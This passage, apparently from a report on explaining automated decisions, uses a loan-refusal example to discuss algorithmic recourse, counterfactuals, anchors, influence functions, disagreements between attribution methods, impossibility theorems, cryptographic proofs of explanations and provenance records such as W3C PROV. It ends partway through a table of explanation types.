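Recourse is a change the person can make to obtain a better decision. Many counterfactuals offer none because they require impossible changes, such as becoming younger or undoing a genuine late payment. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses the phrase "reasons without recourse" for explanations that highlight inputs that would not help if changed. The short credit history is an example, since it adds 5 points but lengthening it alone still leaves a score of 52. The paper proposes scoring each input by the probability that a random permitted change to it achieves the desired result. If the goal is to avoid automatic refusal, the debt ratio and the late payment each score 1 and the history scores 0. If the goal is automatic approval, all three score 0.

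Methods that look for recourse therefore restrict which inputs may change, but the restriction can be too loose. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods, partly on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It fixes age, race and sex but lets criminal history change, although a defendant can't take back a past conviction. Barocas and colleagues point out that a tight restriction has a different drawback, because advice limited to what people can control may hide that the decision depended on something they can't. If the law-school search had treated race as fixed, black students would have seen only the exam scores they needed.

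An action can also change inputs that the counterfactual does not mention. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant has $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that

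balance = 0.3 × salary + other money

The applicant's other money is then $2,500. A salary of $85,000 would bring the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. So a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual.

This calculation illustrates the causal approach of Karimi and colleagues. It infers the person's unexplained circumstances from the current data, sets the input that the person acts on to its new value, recalculates everything that depends on that input, and then runs the model. The search is for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the most similar profile. Karimi and colleagues prove that making just the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs do not affect any others.

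Side effects can also make recourse harder. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit and an applicant who is 0.5 units short. If spending stayed the same, 0.5 units of extra income would be enough. If people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs a full unit, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

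The causal approach requires somebody to know what affects what. Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models because they are hard to build and to explain to the public. Even excellent data may not be enough. Plečko and colleagues construct two imaginary worlds that produce identical data, including in experiments. In one world, an action raises an applicant's score from 0.5 to 1.5, past the required 1, while in the other the same action leaves the same applicant at 0.5. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that aims only for a high probability of success and needs only a diagram of which inputs affect which.

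Barocas and colleagues list several other assumptions that are easy to miss:

- Each change in an input corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise or finding a better-paid job, but a new job resets the length of employment, which may itself count against the applicant.
- The decision can be separated from the rest of the person's life. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance shouldn't stay put to please a credit model.
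- More of a good thing always helps. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five, so someone who overshoots the target could be worse off.
- There are only two outcomes. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate learns nothing about how to get a low one, and the lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

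A lender could deal with some of these by asking applicants about their plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that lenders would then need to know a great deal about people's private lives.

### Whether the advice still works later

A counterfactual describes the same person at the same moment with one thing changed. Someone who reapplies does so later, when other things have changed too. Plečko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who scored 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours adds 1 point, so the student would have passed had they attended. At the resit, the student has the same ability but different levels of sleep and stress. In the researchers' model, attending office hours gives this student only a 50% chance of passing the resit.

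The wider economy changes as well. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated advice on three datasets with trends over time. On the loan data, six versions of existing methods gave advice that worked for 78% to 92% of people at first, but for only 7% to 39% if they acted on it 50 time steps later. Advice from a method that forecasts the trend still worked for 72% on average, though this varied widely between runs. On the income data, none of the six success rates fell by more than about 11 percentage points. The researchers added the trends themselves, because banks' data on people who reapply are rarely public, so the results don't show how quickly advice stops working at a real lender.

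Advice can even stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical employer whose model favours applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the employer recommends more activity, applicants can use tools that generate it automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, and the next version of the model may ignore it. Recommending a master's degree is safer because studying for it makes people better at the job.

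König and colleagues tested this by refitting models on data that included people who had followed the advice. In a setting based on real college grades, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from standard counterfactuals or from causal recourse of Karimi's kind. It didn't fall when the advice was limited to actions that would improve the person's true grades. The test was hard on the standard methods because the researchers had made the superficial change easier than the real improvement. Still, they sensibly recommend that organisations suggest only actions that make people better qualified. The lender would first need to find out whether a high debt ratio causes default.

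Competition is also a problem when places are limited, as at schools. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a case where applicants all improve as advised, but a newcomer with a higher score takes one of the places.

Some methods are designed to give recommendations that still work after the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven of them with neural networks, using one German credit dataset for the current model and another for the future one. The share of recommendations that worked under both models ranged from 34% to 100%. LARR, the method that scored 100%, found no valid recommendation for a neural network on COMPAS. The samples were small, usually no more than 50 people. Robust recommendations can also be too demanding to follow. For a simple linear model on COMPAS, three of these methods recommended changing all seven inputs on average,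 compared with one for the method of Wachter and colleagues.

A legal guarantee might work better than a better search method. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have argued that a counterfactual should bind the organisation like a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. The lender would then sometimes have to lend to people it now considers too risky, and might respond by giving vaguer or more demanding advice.

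### Rules that hold near the case

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are nearly always enough for the model to give the same output in cases similar to the applicant's. The researchers who developed LIME proposed anchors in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor's precision is the share of nearby cases meeting its conditions that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. Software estimates precision by sampling, so it can establish with confidence but not certainty that a rule meets the required level. Among the rules that do, the 2016 version picks the shortest, while the version in *MAnchors* (2025) picks the one with the greatest coverage.

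The loan example uses the same neighbourhood as the LIME calculation, in which each input independently keeps the applicant's value with probability 0.8. The output to explain is the automatic refusal.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| If short history, refuse | 64% | 80% |
| If late payment, refuse | 80% | 80% |
| If high debt ratio, refuse | 80% | 80% |
| If late payment and high debt ratio, refuse | 100% | 64% |

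With a required precision of 95%, the anchor is the last rule. It shows the applicant that the length of their history made no difference, which a single counterfactual does not. But the threshold and the neighbourhood are choices, as they are for LIME. If each input keeps its value with probability 0.95, "if late payment, refuse" has a precision of 95% and meets the threshold by itself. This shorter rule would leave out the debt ratio, although a late payment without high debts never leads to automatic refusal.

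Anchors work worst near the boundary between two outcomes. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which applies anchors to star clusters, warns that rules near the boundary can become complicated or cover very few cases. Applicants who narrowly missed approval are near such a boundary, and they probably have the most to gain from an explanation.

### Similar past cases

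A lender could also show the applicant how it treated similar people. For example, it could point to an earlier applicant with the same debts and an equally short history, but no late payment, whose application went to the loan officer. Because this counterfactual uses a real person, it cannot describe someone who could not exist.

Some recourse methods look in the training data for people who got the desired outcome and trace a path towards them. Ahmed and colleagues note that this keeps the advice realistic, but that its quality depends on how many suitable cases the data contain. If a lender has approved few people in circumstances like the applicant's, even the nearest example may be too different to help. FACE, one such method, found valid recommendations for 84% to 96% of people across two datasets and two types of model.

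Real cases usually differ in several ways at once. If the earlier applicant also hadn't moved house recently, the loan applicant might conclude that their own move had counted against them, although the formula ignores it. Choosing the most similar case also requires a measure of distance, with the difficulties that brings. The lender would also be showing one customer another's finances, so it would have to remove or blur details that could identify the earlier applicant.

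### Training examples that moved the prediction

A similar case may have had no effect on the model. To find the examples that did, a data scientist could remove one past loan from the training data, train the model again and see how the applicant's prediction changes. Repeating this for every loan is usually impractical, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They work out how the model would shift if one example counted slightly more or less, and extend that slight shift to complete removal. The estimated change in a prediction f is

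(1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where n is the number of training examples, θ the numbers the model has learned, and ℓ(z, θ) its error on the example z. The two gradients, marked ∇, measure how the prediction and the error respond to small changes in θ. H describes how sharply the average error curves as θ moves, and so how firmly the rest of the data hold θ in place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same estimate to trace a robot's behaviour to its training examples.

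Suppose a lender's model predicts the same default risk for everyone, the 20% rate among 100 past borrowers. Removing one defaulter from the data lowers the prediction to 19/99, or 19.19%, a drop of 0.81 percentage points. For a model fitted by least squares, the formula gives (0.20 − 1)/100, a drop of 0.80 points.

The estimate should also be good for some models that lenders use, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It is much less reliable for neural networks. The formula assumes that a model has a single best setting of θ and that training has reached it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that neural networks may have no single best setting, and that engineers usually stop training before reaching one. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) finds that the estimates often match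 real retraining poorly. They come closer to measuring how the finished model would change if someone adjusted its fit to one example while keeping its settings and its other predictions close to what they were. This isn't the effect of leaving the example out, but it can still help to find mislabelled examples.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray, 2025) reports that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. This estimate is more stable, but it covers many possible models, and an applicant dealt with only one of them.

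A provenance record can show that a particular loan was in the training data, where it came from and which version of the model was trained on it, but it doesn't estimate how much the loan influenced the model. Suppose the false late payment in the loan example also went into the training data for the lender's next model. Among 100,000 examples, it would probably have almost no influence on anyone's score, so a search for influential examples would miss it. A record of the training data would let the lender find it and remove it. The lender would also need such a record to calculate influence, because that requires knowing which examples the model was trained on.

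## How far can explanations computed from a model be trusted?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually does. In the loan example, anyone can check this because the formula fits on one line. A lender using hundreds of decision trees or a neural network has no formula simple enough to check against. It can confirm that its Shapley values add up to the right total, but many other sets of numbers would add up to the same total. Researchers have therefore had to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by comparing methods with each other.

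### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods named different top inputs, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. Different numbers concerned them less, because nearly all of them thought that LIME's coefficients and Shapley values were not comparable. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing and one in which it counted against refusing.

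Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models for four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some people. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Disagreement was worse on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. In a second study, they asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know.

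Much of this disagreement is between correct results. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually a badly posed question, because the methods compute different quantities. For the loan applicant, the debt ratio's Shapley value of 17 and its coefficient of 20 in the LIME-style fit were both correct.

Agreement between explanation methods wouldn't prove much either, because two methods can agree on a wrong answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets a developer control how much they disagree. A lender could send more consistent letters this way, but it would have to change its model to do so.

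### Tests with known answers

A better test uses invented data, because the researcher then knows which inputs matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three artificial tasks, each with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. Katakam trained neural networks on the tasks, explained their predictions with five methods and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The table gives the average rank correlations.

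| Method | Weighted sum | Curved effects | Joint effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies each input by its gradient after filtering out directions in which the gradients were weak across the training data. It did best on this measure but not on all of them. LIME was better at identifying the most important inputs in the weighted-sum task, and SHAP was slightly better in the task with curved effects.

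Katakam also used two real datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. Because the true answer was not known for these datasets, Katakam replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. All five methods were nearly tied. Integrated gradients came first on the income data and LIME on the credit card data, while AGOP-IxG came last on the income data.

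These scores should be read with caution because Katakam calculated the true attributions from the function that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks got every training example right but only about 85% of new ones. Some of the training labels were deliberately wrong, so the networks must have memorised noise and may have used irrelevant inputs. SHAP assigned about half of its total to irrelevant inputs in the joint-effects task, and part of that could have accurately described what the network used. The "true" attributions for these tasks were also calculated by multiplying inputs by gradients, which is close to the method AGOP-IxG uses.

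LIME's fall from 0.70 to 0.23 is still informative. A weighted sum summarises another weighted sum well, but it does badly when inputs interact, as the debt ratio and the late payment do in the loan example.

### Running the same method twice

The same method can give different explanations of the same model's decision about the same person. Kernel SHAP usually relies on a sample of reference cases, and a new sample produces new attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* on four datasets, with five runs and 100 reference cases per run, a sample size common in the SHAP software's tutorials.

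In one example, a neural network trained on the German Credit dataset confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad risk. Two runs of the explanation method on the same model and applicant each give three main reasons, with no overlap. One run gives the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. The other gives savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

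The straight-line distance between two sets of attributions, a common measure of stability, can miss this because small changes in the numbers are enough to reorder the top of the list. A newer way of choosing the reference cases did not remove the problem. Condensing the reference data into a few typical cases made the runs more alike, but the results could then be far from those for the full reference data. Retraining the model also caused variation, generally more than the sampling did on the smaller datasets and less on the larger ones.

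Lenders can avoid some of this variation. Exact Shapley values for tree models stay the same as long as the reference data do. For other models, a larger sample reduces the variation but takes longer to compute. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to compute one explanation for each of 9,000 people, even with 100 reference cases. A lender could also fix the random seed so that the software always draws the same sample. This would make the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, and another seed might have produced three other reasons.

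### Equally good models with different reasons

Suppose the lender in the loan example replaced its formula with

risk = 10 + 22D + 20L + 2T

With the same limits of 50 and 20, this formula approves, refers and refuses the same applicants as the original. But compared with somebody who has no risk factors, the loan applicant now gets 22 points for the debt ratio, 20 for the late payment and 2 for the short history. The main reason is now the debt ratio instead of the late payment, although each explanation is faithful to its own formula.

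Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often real models differ like this. The study trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and kept only the cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68% on average. In 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and about 77% differed on at least one of the top three inputs. Tree models agreed more with each other (0.68 on average) than with logistic regression (0.42), which can't represent a joint effect like the 10DL term unless somebody adds it by hand. Among COMPAS defendants rated high-risk by both logistic regression and one type of tree model, the main reason was age for the logistic regression and prior convictions for the tree model.

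The 35.4% figure depends on the cut-off and the data. With a cut-off of 0.3, it falls to 18%. At 0.5, it ranges from under 20% for a banknote dataset to over 60% for a text dataset. The models also agreed only on the label for each case, not on the score, so they could have worked differently.

A follow-up experiment does not firmly establish Thackshanaramana's conclusion that the type of model accounts for the whole difference between the rankings. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds ranked the inputs identically, while the rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.37. But XGBoost uses hardly any randomness on its default settings, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical.

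Thackshanaramana suggests that organisations train several models and, for each person, average the rank correlations between the models' explanations. A further model agreed with the others 89% of the time when this average was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The score has no formal guarantee, but a loan officer could use it to decide which explanations to treat as doubtful.

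Correlated inputs cause a similar problem within one type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If a lender retrains a credit model 20 times with different seeds, each can rank as the top driver about half the time.

They also prove a limit on any ranking of inputs for a model as a whole. Suppose that training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on debt. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs above the other, and a stable ranking must be the same for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore wrong about one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The proof assumes only that training can produce both models, which seems to be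 common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie when the order isn't settled. This suits a data scientist who wants to know what matters in the data, but it suits the loan applicant less well, because the refusal came from one model and the average describes many models.

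### What the theorems rule out

Suppose instead that the lender kept its original formula but added 25 points for anyone with exactly two of the three risk factors. Models that learn from data can contain odd rules like this. The loan applicant has all three factors, so the risk is still 57, and the Shapley values are still 17, 20 and 5. But a normal debt ratio, which would have lowered the risk to 35 under the original formula, would raise it to 60 under the new one. An applicant who reads "debt ratio: 17 points" can't tell which formula the lender uses.

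Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, that meet two conditions. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. Second, when the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

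Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising and falling. Then take any rule that guesses between them from the attribution alone. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of guessing right across models that rise, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across models that fall. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than that.

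The theorem applies only if the input varies over a continuous range, some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the model comes from a family rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, such as reasonably large neural networks. The loan example has yes-or-no inputs, so it only illustrates the idea. If the reader knows that the model is a weighted sum, the theorem doesn't apply, and the attributions do show whether each input raises or lowers the score.

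It is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten neural networks for each of eight datasets. They tried to infer from attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. These tests considered changes of up to a tenth of an input's range, and the researchers found similar results with limits from a hundredth to a half.

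Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what one wants to know and testing the model directly. To find out whether a normal debt ratio would help the loan applicant, the lender can change D to 0 and run the formula once. Harder questions take more runs. The researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs (not many for a credit model) would be enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs, provided its output can't change abruptly.

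Günther and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which an explanation is informative if the reader learns anything from it about how the model treats other cases, beyond what the prediction already revealed. They start with every model the reader considers possible and discard those that would have given a different prediction or explanation. If the remaining models can still label a random sample of other cases in all the ways that were possible without the explanation, the reader has learned nothing useful from it.

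Counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be any smooth function, and anchors fail it if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. For instance, learning that a debt ratio of 30% would have secured the loan doesn't show that 29% would have. Both become informative when the reader knows that the model is simple enough, meaning that its score can't change too quickly or its tree is shallow. A lender could therefore make its counterfactuals more useful by publishing an accurate limit on how quickly the model's score can change.

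Another theorem shows that attributions cannot always provide useful advice if they are robust, meaning that they change only gradually from one applicant to the next. Many researchers want attributions to be robust. Suppose a lender approves loans with terms of up to four years or at least six, and applicants can change the term by up to a year. Someone who asks for 4.9 years should shorten the term, and someone who asks for 5.1 should lengthen it. A robust attribution would have to pass through zero between "shorten" and "lengthen". It would therefore provide no advice at exactly five years, although that applicant could get the loan by changing the term a year in either direction.

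Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, under mild conditions on what counts as a good enough result and which changes people can make, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and a reliable guide to recourse. The result also covers counterfactual explanations. Some models, such as weighted sums, need not cause this conflict.

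To get around this, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options, so the applicant in the middle would see both. This seems better than insisting on robustness, because the applicants at 4.9 and 5.1 years need opposite advice, and an explanation that obscured the difference would help neither.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A lender's freedom to choose how its decisions are explained matters more when its interests conflict with the applicant's. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a customer who suspects that a bank discriminated. A bank that expects a complaint would rather give reasons that nobody can contest, and it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings,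 the reference data and the model. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different true counterfactuals for each applicant in the German Credit dataset.

The lender in the loan example could compare the applicant with someone who also has a late payment, but has a normal debt ratio and a long history. That person's risk is 30. The explanation would then attribute 22 of the 27 points of difference to the debt ratio, 5 to the short history and none to the late payment. Every number is correct, yet the applicant would not find out about the late payment on their file. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations.

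An outsider would struggle to object to the lender's choice, since no theorem shows that a different choice is correct. The explanations may not even reveal that a model is useless. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones, and the SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. Bilodeau and colleagues give much the same advice. It is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant usually cannot run the lender's model.

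The argument is weaker if the lender can't choose how to explain a refusal after seeing the case. A rule could fix the method, the settings and the reference group before the first application arrives, so that the lender would have to explain every refusal in the same way. Someone other than the lender would need to approve the rule, or the lender could pick a convenient method at the start. That person would also have to accept one convention as good enough, knowing that others are equally defensible. The lender could still choose among equally accurate models, which is harder to regulate.

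### Models simple enough to read

Bordt and colleagues see one way to remove the lender's discretion, which is to forbid models that nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already called in 2019 for an end to explaining opaque models after the fact, because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). An organisation that uses a short scoring formula or a small decision tree needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. The lender in the loan example could print its formula with the applicant's values filled in, and nobody would have to decide how to split the shared ten points.

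The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. In Thackshanaramana's tests across the 24 datasets, logistic regression was right on 79.2% of test cases on average and XGBoost on 82.7%. This gap is only a rough guide, because the datasets came from fields as different as medicine, physics and finance, and every model used its default settings. More flexible readable models, such as those that add up a separate curve for each input, might do better than logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found a linear model about as accurate as a random forest. The gap varies with the data, so a lender should train and compare both kinds of model before concluding that it needs the complicated one.

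Using a readable model doesn't determine which reasons a lender will give. The two formulas that refuse exactly the same people each fit on one line, but their main reasons differ. Still, the applicant could see how whichever formula the lender used led to the refusal. A simple form doesn't guarantee readability, because a weighted sum of 200 overlapping inputs is hard for anyone to follow.

### Proof that the lender followed its own procedure

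A lender with a secret model could agree to an explanation method and then not use it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic check. Before any applications arrive, the lender fixes the settings of the explanation method and publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties the lender to one set of model weights without revealing them. Each applicant then receives a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is a small file that shows the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed procedure and reveals nothing else about the model.

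LIME depends on randomly drawn imaginary cases, so a dishonest lender might keep drawing until it liked the result. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two numbers together determine the draw. The proof checks that LIME's fitted formula is close to the best possible one, which is easier than fitting it again.

In tests on three datasets, two of them about credit, producing a proof for a neural network took up to about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof file was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with a different outcome took almost five minutes. These times are practical for a loan application, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to suit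 the cryptography reduced their accuracy by about 1%. The tests don't show how long a proof would take for the much larger models that many lenders use.

ExpProof would guarantee that the lender used the same model and method for everyone, but not that the model is sound or that LIME describes it faithfully. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could commit to a corrupted model. ExpProof also doesn't check the inputs, so the loan applicant would receive a valid proof even though the late payment is somebody else's.

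## How is an explanation made from the recorded history of a decision?

In the loan example, somebody has to trace the late payment back to its source to discover that it belongs to another person. Database researchers have worked on this kind of tracing for decades. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished between where the data in a query's result came from and why the result was there. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys work on both questions and on how the query produced the result.

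Suppose the lender's software sets L by running a query that compares the application, a, with a credit agency's payment records and finds one late payment, r, under a similar name. With the definitions in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024), the three answers are:

- Where-provenance is the place the data came from, such as the date field in r.
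- Why-provenance is the set of rows that guarantees the result, here a and r together.
- How-provenance also shows how the query combined the rows. A common notation multiplies rows that the query needed together and adds up alternatives, which gives a × r. If a second late payment, s, had matched too, it would be a × r + a × s.

The how-provenance shows what a correction would change. If the agency deletes r, the lender can replace r with 0. Then a × r is 0, so L becomes 0 and the applicant's risk falls from 57 to 32. If the applicant had a second late payment on record, a × s would remain and L would still be 1.

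### The PROV model

A loan decision can involve several firms, a model and a loan officer, whereas a query is a single calculation in a database. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general data model for provenance records. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as an application form, a credit score or a trained model. An activity is something that happened, such as training the model or reviewing an application. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

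Named relations connect these elements into a graph. The table applies the main ones to the loan example.

| PROV relation | What it connects | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity to entity | The matching step used the agency's late-payment entry |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity to activity | The matching step produced the value L = 1 |
| wasDerivedFrom | entity to entity | L = 1 came from the agency's entry |
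| wasAttributedTo | entity to agent | The agency supplied the entry |
| wasAssociatedWith | activity to agent | The lender's software carried out the matching |
| actedOnBehalfOf | agent to agent | The software worked for the lender |

An investigator could follow these links back from the refusal to the score, to L = 1, to the matching step, and then to the agency's entry and the applicant's form. Comparing the names on the entry and the form would expose the mistake. But PROV supplies only the vocabulary, and the lender decides how much to record. If its system logs everything before the model as one activity called "data preparation", the graph is still valid PROV, but nobody can find the matching step in it.

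### The loan demonstrator

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, investigated whether software could turn such a graph into the explanations that data protection law calls for. In three months, computer scientists at King's College London and legal experts at the University of Southampton built an online demonstrator with help from the ICO. It simulates a lender whose model predicts the probability that a borrower won't repay. The lender uses the same limits as in the loan example, 50% and 20%.

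The team used two workshops with ICO experts to choose what to explain. They listed questions that applicants might ask, given their legal rights, and grouped the questions into categories. Then they wrote sample answers and worked out what a provenance record would have to contain for software to produce those answers.

The workshops produced thirteen kinds of explanation, of which the demonstrator delivers eight.

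| Kind of explanation | A question it answers | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Did a person take part in the decision? | Yes |
| Data inclusion | What kinds of data did the lender use? | Yes |
| Data exclusion | What data did it ignore? | Yes |
| Data source | Where did it get the data? | Yes |
| Data accuracy | Are the data right? | Yes |
| Data currency | Are they recent enough? | Yes |
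| Profile-related fairness | Did similar applicants get similar treatment? | No |
| Discrimination-related fairness | Did my gender count against me? | No |
| Performance | Is the pipeline accurate enough? | Yes |
| Responsibility | Who chose the data? | Yes |
| Process | How does the lender set its limits? | No |
| Systemic discrimination or bias | Has anyone checked past decisions for bias? | No |
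| Ongoing monitoring | When did someone last test the pipeline? | No |

The first eight rows are mainly for applicants and the other five for the lender. The team left out the three kinds about fairness and bias because people don't agree on how to define them. They also left out process and ongoing monitoring because that work happens outside the software and would need separate documentation. The demonstrator also doesn't explain the model itself.

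The "yes" for data accuracy needs some qualification, because no provenance record can establish that a late payment really happened. The demonstrator shows applicants their data and invites them to look for mistakes. That would probably be enough in the loan example, because the applicant would notice a late payment they didn't recognise.

### Application 48

Huynh and colleagues published the provenance record of one fictitious loan application, number 48. The applicant is a plant operator in Arizona who earns $90,000 a year, rents a home and wants to borrow $35,000 over 60 months to consolidate debts. According to the record, the applicant supplied the form, a credit agency supplied a credit history with nine open accounts and no bankruptcies, and FICO, a US credit-scoring company, supplied a score between 700 and 704.

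Software then converted these data into inputs for the model. The score became 702, the middle of its range, and the income became its logarithm, about 4.95. The record contains the values before and after, so anyone who has it can check these conversions. Other inputs are harder to trace, including an interest rate of 17.09% and a loan grade of D1, neither of which appears among the values listed for the three sources. The graph links the inputs as a group to the sources, so it doesn't show where each input came from.

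The model calculated a probability of 0.354 that the applicant would not repay, in about six milliseconds, and the system recommended approval. Because the probability was above the 20% limit for automatic approval, the application went to a loan officer, identified as staff/112. The officer used the three sources and the recommendation, followed the lender's 2019 review policy, and refused the loan.

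To explain whether a person took part in the decision, the demonstrator uses a query and a text template. The query searches the graph for items with labels such as "human-led activity", and the results fill the gaps in the template. The applicant reads that a credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation and sees a list of what the officer used. The applicant does not learn why the officer rejected the recommendation, because the record contains no reason.

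The researchers simulated the officer and the decision in this record, as is clear from the timestamps, which show that the whole process took 0.42 seconds. At a real lender, such a short time would suggest that staff were confirming or changing recommendations without reading the files, something no feature attribution or counterfactual could reveal.

The demonstrator is still online as part of a follow-up project called PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions). For application 301, from November 2025, PLEAD's software lists the applicant's job title, address and number of mortgage accounts among the data that the lender considered. The next answer lists the same three items among the data that the lender excluded. Both answers are probably true in a sense, because the lender collected the items and then removed them before running the model, but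 an applicant would see a contradiction.

The demonstrator also lets applicants change their home ownership status and run the decision again. This is a counterfactual test, so its explanation comes from the model, but the software can offer it alongside the answers from the record.

### Nine ways to classify an explanation

An organisation may need to produce dozens of explanations, some required by law and others useful for its own purposes. Tsakalakis and colleagues developed a classification to help sort them. They originally called it a taxonomy, but in the 2024 version they call it a typology and don't claim that it is exhaustive. The table applies its nine dimensions to the reasons that an English school admissions authority must give when it refuses a child a place.

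| Dimension | What it covers | Refused school place |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Law, official guidance or internal policy | The School Admissions Code |
| Timing | Before or after the event it explains | After |
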